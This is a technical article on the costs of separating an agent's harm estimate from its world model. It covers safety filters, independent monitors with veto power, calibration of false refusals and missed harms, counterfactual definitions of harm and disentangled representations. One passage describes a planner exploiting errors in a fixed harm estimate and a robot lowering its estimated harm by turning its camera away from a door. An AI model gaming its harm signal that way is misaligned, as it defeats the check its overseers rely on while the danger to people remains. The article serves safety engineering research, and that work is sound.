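# Costs of architecturally separating harm estimates from an agent's world model

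## What it means to separate a harm estimate from a world model

Some artificial agents plan by predicting what each available action would lead to and choosing among the predictions. Such an agent needs a world model, the part that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how actions change it. If its actions can injure people or break things, it also needs a harm estimate, which is a predicted probability or amount of harm from a state or an action. Engineers can build the harm estimate into the world model, or they can give it its own training labels, network, sensors or computer. They usually separate the two so that pressure to finish the task doesn't distort the harm estimate, but the estimate may then lose access to what the world model has learned about how harm happens. How serious that loss is depends on which of these parts they separate.

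### The parts of an agent

A delivery robot might carry parcels along the corridor of an apartment building and have to pass a door that people come through. Such robots exist. *Look Further* (2026) describes a delivery robot for residential buildings in Toyota's Woven City, and *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that fetches water bottles and flashlights, presses door buttons and gives way to people in the doorway.

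The robot receives observations from its camera and sends actions to its wheels. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a paper on visual world models, calls the rules by which the current state and an action determine the next state the environment's dynamics. A camera image holds far too many numbers for the robot to predict them all several steps ahead, so a network called the encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions an early system that reduced images of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next latent from the current latent and a possible action. The planner chains these predictions to compare the predicted outcomes of many action sequences, and picks the sequence that best serves the task.

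The harm estimate can attach to the same chain. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, write the whole arrangement in three lines:

- encoder: z = E(o), from observation o to latent z
- dynamics: z′ ~ f(z, a), from latent z and action a to the next latent z′
- harm classifier: r = ℓ(z), a margin that is negative when the state is unsafe

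A classifier that looks only at the present state is not enough, though. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, and no driver can save it. The delivery robot is in the same position if it rolls at full speed towards a closed door that someone is about to open. One way to take the future into account, which Kim and colleagues use, is to score each action by

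Q(z, a) = min{ r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

The score is the smaller of the robot's current margin and the best margin it can still secure after the action. The formula is recursive, so it covers all later steps. It also contains z′, the predicted next latent. Any estimate of future harm has to use an existing dynamics model or learn an equivalent, and this requirement causes most of the problems with separation.

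The system also needs a way to act on the estimate. The planner can use it when choosing actions, or a safety filter can use it to check each action the planner proposes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a filter as a monitor that evaluates commands and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. For the delivery robot, the replacement would usually be braking.

### Five degrees of separation

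The table lists what the harm estimate still has in common with the rest of the agent under each arrangement.

| Degree | Observations | Encoder | Harm labels change the world model | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint head | shared | shared | yes | the agent's own software |
| Frozen-latent head | shared | shared | no | the agent's own software |
| Separate encoder | shared | its own | no | the agent's own software |
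| Separate inputs | its own | its own | no | the agent's own software |
| Separate system | shared or its own | its own, if it has one | no | an independent monitor |

A joint head is a harm predictor that reads the world model's latent and whose training also changes the encoder. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) train their world model on a single loss that sums the errors in predicting the next latent, reconstructing the observation, predicting reward and predicting harm, which they call cost. Errors in predicting harm therefore change the same encoder as errors in reconstructing the observation. Only the labels and the last layers of the network are used solely for harm.

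With a frozen-latent head, the harm classifier's training signal no longer reaches the world model. Engineers train the world model without harm labels, fix its weights, and then fit a classifier to its latent. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) trains such a classifier to detect obstacles and applies it to the latents that the world model predicts during planning. *AnySafe* (2025) inserts a small two-layer network that maps the latent to a space holding only the features relevant to failure. The classifier can still use the dynamics model, but its training does not affect what the encoder keeps.

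Joint and frozen-latent heads are easy to confuse in the literature. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three of these designs on a simulated robot task and cites Kim and colleagues as an example of a classifier on a frozen world model. But Kim and colleagues backpropagated the harm error through the entire world model in one of their two tasks, heating wax in a pan, so that version is a joint head.

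A separate encoder has its own weights but reads the same observations as the world model. In Mootz and colleagues' version, the planner proposes an action using the world model's latent, and the filter checks that action using a second latent trained only on harm labels. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, obtain such encoders either by fine-tuning a general-purpose vision network for the safety task or by training one from scratch. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains its representation on the agent's own past experience under many different policies. In all of these designs, the separate encoder still shares a camera with the rest of the agent.

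Separate inputs remove that too. The delivery robot's harm predictor might read a pressure mat on the far side of the door while the world model reads the camera. Kim and colleagues use an infrared camera to measure the heat of a pan that looks the same hot or cold, and a touch sensor to help tell whether an opaque bottle is full. However, they feed these readings into the world model itself, so their work supports adding sensors but does not yet support giving the harm predictor separate ones.

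A separate system has its own hardware or process and the power to block or override the agent. Hobbs and colleagues describe a mechanism that takes the main controller's command and passes on the nearest safe command, regardless of how the main controller works internally. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses a similar structure for cars, in which a checker can approve the driving software's proposals, reject them, or switch to a minimal-risk fallback. Safety monitors are common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

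A higher degree of separation does not always include the lower ones. For example, a monitor with its own computer may have independent authority but still depend on the robot's only camera for its observations.

### Why designers separate

The most common argument for separation is that a single score lets an agent trade harm against its other goals. Suppose the delivery robot adds everything into one score. The penalty is 2 points for the delay of waiting for a person to come through the door and 50 points for a collision, and the planner estimates a 3 percent chance of a collision. The expected penalty for going ahead is 1.5 points, so the robot goes ahead. If the building manager then raises the lateness penalty to 5 points, the robot will go ahead whenever the chance of a collision is below 10 percent, rather than 4 percent, although nobody decided that collisions had become more acceptable.

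SafeDreamer (Huang et al.) avoids this by maximising expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. Two of its variants do combine reward and cost in one expression, reward − λ(cost − b), where b is the limit. But the designer doesn't fix the exchange rate λ in advance; training raises it for as long as the cost stays above the limit. SafeDreamer needs little separation to do this, as it uses a joint head and shares the encoder, dynamics and observations. Keeping harm out of the reward is therefore a good reason for separate labels and a separate score, but not, on its own, for separate weights.

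People can also audit separate labels. Kim and colleagues counted a pouring motion as a failure when more than five grains of rice visibly spilled. Anyone can object to that rule or recheck the recordings against it. A single number that combines punctuality and collisions is much harder to dispute, because nobody can tell how much the collisions contributed to it.

Testing the harm module alone requires a stronger separation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety mechanism is generally simpler to verify than a controller built for performance, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. *Certified Control* (2021) similarly argues for an isolated, simpler safety controller with a veto, which keeps the trusted part of the system small. A joint head would need retesting after every update to the world model, because each update also changes the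 head. Test results for a frozen-latent head hold only for the encoder it was tested with, so the head must be tested again if that encoder is retrained.

The remaining reason to separate the harm estimate from the world model is to keep one fault from disabling both. Separate weights do little to prevent this, because two encoders that use the same camera will both fail if its lens fogs up. The two parts need separate inputs to guard against a broken sensor and separate systems to guard against a computer crash.

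### What separation may cost

Theorists worry most about losing information. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) state that a world model can support causal reasoning only if it has access to the variables that drive both its predictions and the value of outcomes. Separation can violate this condition in two ways. An encoder trained without harm labels may discard a strip of shadow under a door, which matters little for predicting the next image but a great deal for knowing whether someone is standing behind the door. A harm predictor with its own encoder may keep the shadow but never learn how fast the door swings.

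Mootz and colleagues prove a simple result about the first of these failures. Suppose the encoder gives the same latent to two states, one with a person behind the door and one without. Any filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action must return the same decision in both. If driving on is harmful in one state and safe in the other, the filter will be wrong in one of them, however good its classifier is. A second encoder can recover the shadow if it appears in the image, but not a person who left no trace there. Hand-built categories also merge states. The software on Snowdy and colleagues' robot classifies doors as open or closed, and it classified a door that someone was holding partly open as closed.

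Another suspected drawback is having to learn the dynamics twice. When Tabbara and colleagues adjusted an encoder to their safety task, its latents shifted, and the dynamics model trained on the old latents no longer applied. A team in that position can train a second dynamics model, or it can train the classifier directly on labels of which actions end badly. The second option amounts to learning a rough dynamics model, usually from far fewer examples. According to Zidan and colleagues, one advantage of a world model is that engineers can, in principle, reuse what it has learned with new rewards, goals or planners. With a separate harm encoder, they lose part of that advantage.

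Two models can also disagree. If the planner predicts an empty doorway and the filter predicts a collision, the robot brakes. The planner's model has not changed, so it may well propose the same move a moment later. *Physical AI* asks for rules on returning control to the planner without excessive switching, and such rules have to prevent this cycle. Disagreement is useful, though, because it reveals that at least one model is wrong, whereas the two parts of a joint head can share a mistake without any disagreement to reveal it.

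Planners can also exploit errors in a harm estimate that stays fixed during the search. As Zidan and colleagues note, planners are known to do this with learned models, because a search through many action sequences tends to turn up the ones the model wrongly favours. Kim and colleagues raise the problem of a controller that learns to avoid observing failure instead of avoiding failure. For example, a delivery robot that turned its camera away from the door would lower its harm estimate without reducing the danger. Joint heads are vulnerable too, but engineers can keep retraining them as the planner finds their errors, whereas a module frozen for certification stays unchanged until the next certification.

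### Missed harm and false refusal

A harm estimate that decides whether an action may proceed can let a harmful action through, which is a missed harm, or block a safe one, which is a false refusal. Neither error rate means much alone, because a filter that refuses every action has no missed harms but also blocks every safe action.

The same defect can make a filter miss a harm or refuse a safe action. In the example of the person behind the door, the encoder can't tell the two states apart. A filter that accepts both misses a harm, and one that refuses both stops the robot in front of an empty doorway. The two filters differ only in their threshold, the harm score above which they refuse. Similarly, *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that errors in the dynamics model can make a filter overly conservative or, more dangerously, overconfident.

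To calibrate the threshold, engineers compute harm scores for n held-out harmful actions and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. For 99 actions and δ = 0.05, this is the fifth smallest. If a new harmful action comes from the same distribution as the held-out actions, and nobody tuned the score on the held-out actions, the chance that the new action scores below the threshold is at most δ.

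This bound on missed harm holds even for a poor harm estimate, but Mootz and colleagues observe that a worse classifier typically refuses more safe actions. So after calibration, losing information through separation will tend to cause more false refusals. The bound is not guaranteed when a planner searches for high-reward actions, because the actions it proposes need not resemble the held-out ones. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave the extension to planned actions for future work. Until then, a robot can pass calibration and still miss more harm than δ when the planner chooses its actions.

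## What a harm estimate loses when it cannot see the state of the world

Neither training nor calibration can make up for information that a harm estimate never receives. Information theory gives the exact size of the shortfall.

### Measuring the shortfall

The measure uses four quantities:

- H is the harm to predict: 1 if the action leads to harm within a set time and 0 if it doesn't.
- Z is the latent of the harm channel, the channel being the inputs, weights and labels dedicated to the harm estimate.
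- W is the state of the world, such as where things are and how fast they are moving.
- A is the proposed action.

Log loss scores a predicted probability by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the estimate gave to what then happened. If harm truly follows with probability p and the estimate is q, the average loss is p log₂(1/q) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = p. So the best possible estimate equals the true frequency of harm among all situations that share the same Z and A. Write L*(H | Z, A) for the average loss of that estimate, and L*(H | Z, A, W) for the loss of the best estimate that also receives W. Then

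L*(H | Z, A) − L*(H | Z, A, W) = I(H; W | Z, A).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that W adds about H once Z and A are known. It is never negative, because an estimate that receives W can ignore it. It is zero only when Z and A already contain all the information W provides about harm.

The formula includes the action because the shortfall differs between actions. For example, the state of the door greatly affects the harm from driving on but hardly affects the harm from standing still.

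Bits are a convenient unit here, but other units are also defensible. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) examines which loss functions value extra information consistently, requiring that reprocessing the data never increase that value. Mutual information is the only measure that qualifies, up to a constant factor, when there are three or more possible outcomes. With only two, such as harm and no harm, a family of measures qualifies, including squared error.

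### Why a reading of present harm is rarely enough

Many harm channels detect harm that is already under way, such as contact on a bumper or heat in a motor. Harm one second from now depends on positions and speeds that do not yet affect those readings.

In planning theory, an information state is a summary of the past that is good enough to plan with. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines it as a quantity that summarises all the information so far, with each new information state computed from the previous one, the last action and the latest observation. A bumper reading does not summarise the past, because each new value replaces the last.

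Engineers can add memory to a harm estimate, but this recovers only some of the missing state. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes environments whose hidden state carries more information about the next observation than the complete history of observations does. If nothing has touched a bumper sensor, its history is all zeros, and storing more of that history won't reveal a moving door. Detecting the door requires another sensor or a connection to the world model.

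The shortfall therefore comes mainly from separate inputs. A separate encoder still receives the camera's view of the door, so its shortfall can in principle be zero. The world model contains only an estimate of W, so access to it could add at most I(H; W | Z, A).

### The opening door

Suppose the delivery robot's harm channel reads only the bumper. The door is opening on 10 percent of the robot's passes, and driving on then causes harm with probability 0.5. On the other passes, the probability is 0.01. The bumper reads zero either way, so the best estimate on every pass is the average, 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059.

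That constant estimate of 5.9 percent has a log loss of 0.32 bits per pass. An estimate with access to the door's state has a loss of 1 bit on passes when the door is opening and 0.08 bits on the rest, for an average of 0.17. The difference is 0.15 bits, nearly half of the constant estimate's loss. Squared error falls from 0.056 to 0.034, or by 39 percent.

How this affects the robot's behaviour depends on the stakes. Suppose stopping has a loss of 1 and the robot chooses whichever option has the lower expected loss. The table gives missed harms and false refusals as shares of all passes.

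| Cost of harm | Harm estimate | What the robot does | Missed harm | False refusal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | without the door's state | always drives on | 5.9% | 0% | 0.59 |
| 10 | with the door's state | stops if the door is opening | 0.9% | 5.0% | 0.19 |
| 20 | without the door's state | always stops | 0% | 94.1% | 1.00 |
| 20 | with the door's state | stops if the door is opening | 0.9% | 5.0% | 0.28 |

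The same missing 0.15 bits lead to missed harm when the penalty for harm is 10 and to false refusals when it is 20. The switch happens at a penalty of about 17, where 0.059 times the penalty for harm exceeds the penalty for stopping. The loss from the missing information also peaks there, at about 0.75 per pass. The missing information makes no difference when the penalty for harm is below 2, because both robots always drive on, or above 100, because both always stop.

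So the amount of missing information limits how much worse decisions can get, but does not determine it. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) studies this limit for general loss functions. A degraded observation never lowers the best achievable loss, and in the version of the bound that uses ordinary mutual information, it raises that loss by at most √(2σ²I). Here I is the missing information in nats (0.15 bits is 0.104 nats), and σ² measures how widely the loss can vary. If the loss is confined to an interval, σ² can be set to a quarter of the interval's squared width. Omanwar and colleagues let σ² differ between outcomes, which helps when harm is rare and severe. In the door example with a loss of 10 for harm, their version bounds the increase at 0.55, when the true increase is 0.40. Using a single worst-case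 σ² gives a bound of 2.06, which is useless because a robot that always stops has a loss of only 1.

Merging states can also create conflicts that checking the states in pairs does not reveal. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, give an example with three situations and three responses: ask for clarification, refuse or assist. Asking and assisting are acceptable in the first situation, asking and refusing in the second, and refusing and assisting in the third. Any two situations share an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable in all three. Li and Shen prove that with m responses, the smallest conflicting groups have at most m members. Pairwise checks are therefore enough for a filter that can only allow or block. One such check is Mootz and colleagues' overlap, the share of safe transitions whose latent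 cell also contains an unsafe one. If the robot can also slow down, pairwise checks can miss a conflict among three states.

### Missing information and missing training

The bumper-based estimate will still be 5.9 percent after a million passes, because more data can't make up for a missing input. A separate encoder with the door in view has to learn the dynamics a second time, from its own labels, but its error shrinks with data. After 100 labelled passes it will have seen about ten opening doors, and its estimate of the 0.5 collision probability will typically be off by about 0.16. After 10,000 passes the typical error is about 0.016. Its decisions become reliable sooner than its probabilities. If the penalty for harm is 10, the robot should stop when the probability of harm is above 0.1. After ten opening doors, the estimate will miss that threshold only if there was at most one collision,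 which happens about 1 percent of the time. Real encoders need far more data than this, because they have to find the door in the image first.

Li and Shen make the distinction exact by splitting a controller's excess loss into three parts:

- The information gap is the excess that remains even with the best possible rule on the available inputs.
- The accessibility gap is the extra loss from restricting the controller to a limited family of rules, such as linear ones.
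- The fitting gap is what the trained rule loses compared with the best rule in that family.

Only new inputs can close the information gap. More labels usually shrink the fitting gap, but that gap also includes optimisation failures, which more data alone may not fix.

One experiment measured the information gap in SmolLM2, a small language model. A controller chose whether to ask, refuse or assist based on two on/off features of the model's internal activity, and two people rated the responses from 0 to 1. On 96 requests from policy areas not used for fitting, the best possible rule based on those two features lost 0.117 more than a rule with the full facts. With features from a second training run, the gap was 0.108. These gaps appeared even though the controller also received the text of the policy. On the original 80 requests, which included areas used for fitting, the gaps were only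 about 0.035.

Li and Shen afterwards picked out a pair of requests to illustrate where the loss comes from. One asked for help with an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other asked for fabricated supporting documents. Both had the same two features. Assisting with the first and refusing the second would have given an average loss of 0.05. The best single response to both was to refuse, which would have given an average loss of 0.31 and left the legitimate request unanswered.

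In practice, it is hard to tell which gap a harm channel has. If the latent is continuous, almost every recorded situation has its own latent value, so a flexible enough rule can memorise all the labels and make the information gap look like zero. If a simple classifier fails on the same latent, the information may still be there, because the classifier may be too restricted or badly trained.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

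In the door example, the outcome alone determines whether there was harm, because the robot either hit someone or didn't. Some definitions of harm also depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) motivates its definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 percent, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

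Their definition compares the patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action, here no treatment, and counts only the shortfalls. With Y = 1 for recovery and Y = 0 for death, expected harm is the probability that the patient dies after treatment and would have recovered without it:

harm(a) = P(Y₀ = 1 and Yₐ = 0).

The harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit, the counterpart of harm, is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. In both cases benefit minus harm equals the 0.3 improvement in the recovery rate, so an agent that only maximises recovery is indifferent between the two. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets the agent's aversion to harm.

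No trial can measure this probability directly, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Calculating it requires a structural causal model, which writes each variable as a function of its causes and random noise. Rerunning the model with the same noise and a different action gives the counterfactual outcome.

They then prove that a factual objective, one based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, cannot replace the causal model. For any such objective, some change in how outcomes arise leads the agent to choose an action even though another offers at least as much utility with less expected harm. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem requires only that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default action and that the user's preferences among the actions depend to some degree on the outcomes.

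Suppose a designer penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, so that the agent prefers treatment 1. If the two treatments then swap mechanisms, treatment 1 becomes the one that sometimes kills. Both recovery rates are still 80 percent and the agent's data look exactly as before, so it still prefers treatment 1 after retraining.

Richens and colleagues prove that their harm-penalised utility never leads to needless harm of this kind, whatever the change, but they assume the agent has the correct causal model of the changed environment. After the swap, no one could tell from outcome data alone that the model needed updating. The theorem proves that at least one damaging change exists for each objective, but it does not establish how common such changes are.

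Their drug study suggests that the difference can matter in ordinary cases. Using a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to randomised trials, they found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90 percent and reduce the effect by only 2 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

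### A rival causal definition

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to measuring harm by comparing an action's outcome with that of a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the estimated harm is zero, even though the drug hurt the patient.

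One account of harm uses a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. People can disagree about the level. On this account, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects tips.

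"Caused" has a technical meaning here, designed for cases in which a second threat would have done the harm if the first had not. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so simply comparing outcomes would show no harm. To apply their test, we hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked and consider what would have happened without the bomb.

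Beckers and colleagues apply the same test to a car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary vehicle. No injury scores 1, the injury from the fence 0.5 and the crash 0. If the default is to do nothing, the basic formula in *Counterfactual harm* gives no harm, since 0.5 is better than 0. Beckers and colleagues find harm, because the fence caused the injury, but not what they call strict harm, because the alternative was worse. If the model also includes the option of alerting the driver, and the driver would have avoided both obstacles, the harm counts as strict.

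Under this definition, a harm channel needs more than outcome probabilities under two actions. It must also represent which threat actually reached the person and include every option the planner had. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, but expect the relevant models to be small. Richens and colleagues reply that this rules out applications such as their drug study, where doses and outcomes are continuous, and that the definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions. Their own account can handle cases like the drone by tracing harm along particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that the modeller gets to choose the paths. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends the causal definition from whether harm occurred to how much.

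### What behaviour reveals about harm

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an auditor can judge an agent's harm estimates from its conduct, without using the causal model. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility under some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the auditor observes the agent. They call such an agent grounded.

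Even then, an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its internal model. In one example, two models agree on the results of two treatments in ordinary patients. For patients whose blood pressure is held high by another drug, the first model predicts average outcomes of 0.8 for the first treatment and 0.2 for the second, while the other model predicts 0.4 and 0.8. Agents using these models would behave alike until they met such a patient. If an agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule out any decision it might make.

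Harm in the familiar environment is easier to pin down. Write r for the rate of good outcomes under the agent's decision and r₀ for the rate under the default. The harm that the agent's model implies, defined as in *Counterfactual harm*, must lie between

max{0, r₀ − r} and min{r₀, 1 − r}.

The inequality printed in the paper has r where the definition of harm in its proof requires 1 − r. With r = 0.8 and r₀ = 0.5 for both treatments, the printed version gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5, which excludes both true values. The corrected range, 0 to 0.2, contains them. Because this range is the same for both treatments, an auditor with perfect outcome statistics could not tell which one kills patients.

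The range narrows when either the decision or the default is safe. If the decision goes wrong only 1 percent of the time, harm is at most 0.01. If the default never goes wrong, the two limits meet at 1 − r, and harm equals the decision's failure rate. This applies to the delivery robot as long as stopping is always safe, so its harm channel can use ordinary collision probabilities without counterfactuals. It does not apply to a car on a motorway, where stopping can itself cause a crash.

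### Whether the causal model has to be the planner's

None of these results requires the harm channel to share the planner's world model. *Counterfactual harm* defines harm in terms of a causal model, and the proofs hold wherever that model is stored. A separate harm channel with its own correct causal model would meet their assumptions. A channel that learned only which outcomes tend to follow which actions would not, and neither would a joint head trained on the same kind of label.

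Sharing the world model might not be enough either. A typical latent dynamics model learns the results of each action separately, so two models could make the same predictions about the treatments and still imply different harms, 0 in one case and 0.1 in the other. This difference disappears if the state contains whatever determines a patient's outcome, because predicting the result of the default action from that state then gives the counterfactual outcome. A more complete W therefore helps with both problems, provided that training recovers the relevant variables, which is a question of identifiability.

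The main argument for letting a harm estimate share the planner's world model is efficiency. On the poster for their paper, Bellot and colleagues list conditions under which earlier theorems imply that an agent has learned a world model. One is that the agent can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment, and another is that it performs well on a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks. A planner may well meet both. A harm channel that answers a single question in a single building doesn't need to meet either condition, and could score well with a table of correlations. If engineers require it to stay accurate through many changes, the first condition suggests that it will also have to learn a causal model, at least of the parts of the world that bear on harm.

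A separate causal model does have one advantage, which is that auditors can inspect it more easily if it is small. The agent's behaviour leaves its implied harm uncertain, so an auditor who wants to know how the agent weighs a treatment against no treatment has to look at the model itself.

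## Whether harm-relevant features can be separated from the rest

A harm channel that uses the world model's latent would be easiest to build and audit if the latent had a separate number for each thing that matters, such as the speed of the door or the brightness of the corridor. Engineers could then pass only the harm-relevant numbers to the harm channel. Researchers call the underlying properties of a scene its factors, and they call a latent disentangled if each true factor has its own coordinate. Whether training reliably produces such a latent depends on identifiability, the guarantee that enough data determines the true factors up to a stated ambiguity. In some results only the order of the coordinates is ambiguous, which is harmless, but in weaker ones each coordinate may combine several factors.

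### What observations alone leave open

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that observations alone cannot give this guarantee. Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the speed of the door and z₂ the brightness of the corridor, both rescaled to standard Gaussian variables and independent of each other. Now mix them:

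u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

This is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a reflection. Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are also independent standard Gaussians. A second model could use u₁ and u₂ as its latent variables, recover z₁ as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ as (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and draw the same image as the first model. The two models produce the same images with the same frequencies, so it is impossible to tell them apart from images alone, however many there are. But in the second model, both latent variables change whenever the door speeds up.

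The general proof extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, Gaussian or not. It converts each factor to its percentile and the percentile to a Gaussian value, rotates the Gaussian values, and converts them back. Any rotation that mixes all the coordinates works, so there are infinitely many entangled models for every disentangled one.

The mixing is reversible, so no information is lost. A harm classifier that reads both u₁ and u₂ can still work out the door's speed. But engineers can no longer pick out one coordinate and know that it represents only the door.

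The theorem does not rule out training methods whose built-in biases happen to suit real images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets whose true factors were known. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a latent and reconstructs the image from it. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to 14,000 models and eight data sets, with the same outcome.

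They also found no reliable sign that more disentangled latents let a classifier learn from fewer examples. This is weak evidence against disentanglement, since few of the models were well disentangled, but it means we should not assume that a harm classifier needs disentangled latents.

### The price of forced independence

Real factors are seldom independent. Doors in an apartment building, for example, open more often at busy times, when the corridor is also noisier and more crowded. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) shows that such correlation makes the problem worse than in the impossibility theorem. Its Proposition 1 concerns a model that treats its latent coordinates as independent when the true factors are not, and it assumes that a smooth, reversible map turns one distribution into the other. Such a model can match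 the data perfectly if and only if its latent is entangled. A disentangled model therefore fits worse than an entangled one when the factors are correlated, whereas with independent factors it is one of many that fit equally well.

The reason is that in a disentangled latent each coordinate depends on one factor. If the coordinates are independent, the model also treats the factors as independent, and it reserves probability for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a crowded corridor in which no door ever opens. Träuble and colleagues show in their proof that the resulting loss in average log-likelihood equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the one the model implies. The best a disentangled model can do is to get each factor's own distribution right, and the divergence that remains is the mutual information between the factors. For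 two Gaussian factors with correlation r, this is

−½ ln(1 − r²) nats per observation.

At r = 0.3 the disentangled model loses 0.05 nats of log-likelihood per observation. At r = 0.8 it loses 0.51 nats, so it typically assigns each observation only 0.6 times the probability it should. The loss reaches 1.96 nats at r = 0.99 and grows without limit as r approaches 1. A model that allows its coordinates to be correlated avoids this loss, so the loss comes from requiring the coordinates to be independent, not from giving each factor its own coordinate.

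Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models to measure how much this matters in practice. For the main part, they trained 2,880 of them with the same six methods on images in which they correlated one pair of factors. A parameter σ set how far the pair could deviate from a straight line, as a fraction of each factor's range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. Their entanglement score measures how strongly two factors share latent coordinates.

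| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two joints of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation on all three data sets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. There, one coordinate typically encoded position along the line on which size and angle varied together, and another encoded the small deviations from that line.

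The entangled latents were still useful. Träuble and colleagues gave one model, trained with σ = 0.2, combinations of size and angle that had never occurred in training. The model reconstructed them correctly, and their latents fell where one would expect from extending the pattern of the training data. A harm classifier on such a latent might therefore still recognise an unfamiliar combination, though the evidence comes from a few models on simple rendered scenes.

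A small number of labelled images was enough to remove much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the true size and angle. At σ = 0.2, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of uncorrelated pairs. The regression failed in some settings, for example when the correlation was spread over more than two coordinates or when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

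### Why harm cannot be independent of the world

Harm depends on where things are and how they move, so making the harm channel's latent statistically independent of the world model's latent has to remove information that one of them needs. Some designers might still want to go this far so that neither latent can distort the other, and at least one project has trained world and harm latents to share no information.

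If the world latent V determines the full state of the world W, and the harm latent U is independent of V, then U is also independent of W. The image is informative about harm only through W, so U contains no information about whether driving on will cause harm. The delivery robot's best estimate from U is therefore the base rate of 5.9 percent on every pass, the same as if its harm channel read only the bumper. This is true even when the camera has a clear view of the door, because the training objective has removed information about the door from U.

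Engineers could instead keep the door in U and remove it from V. The harm estimate then works, but the planner's world model can no longer predict the door or anything that depends on it. If engineers use a penalty rather than a strict constraint, training will settle somewhere between these two outcomes.

Under the Gaussian formula, if a harm score has a correlation of 0.8 with one world factor, a model that treats the two as independent loses 0.51 nats per observation. The loss grows with the correlation, which is higher the better the world factor predicts harm. The loss is therefore small only when the world model contains little information about harm to separate out.

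### What paired observations add

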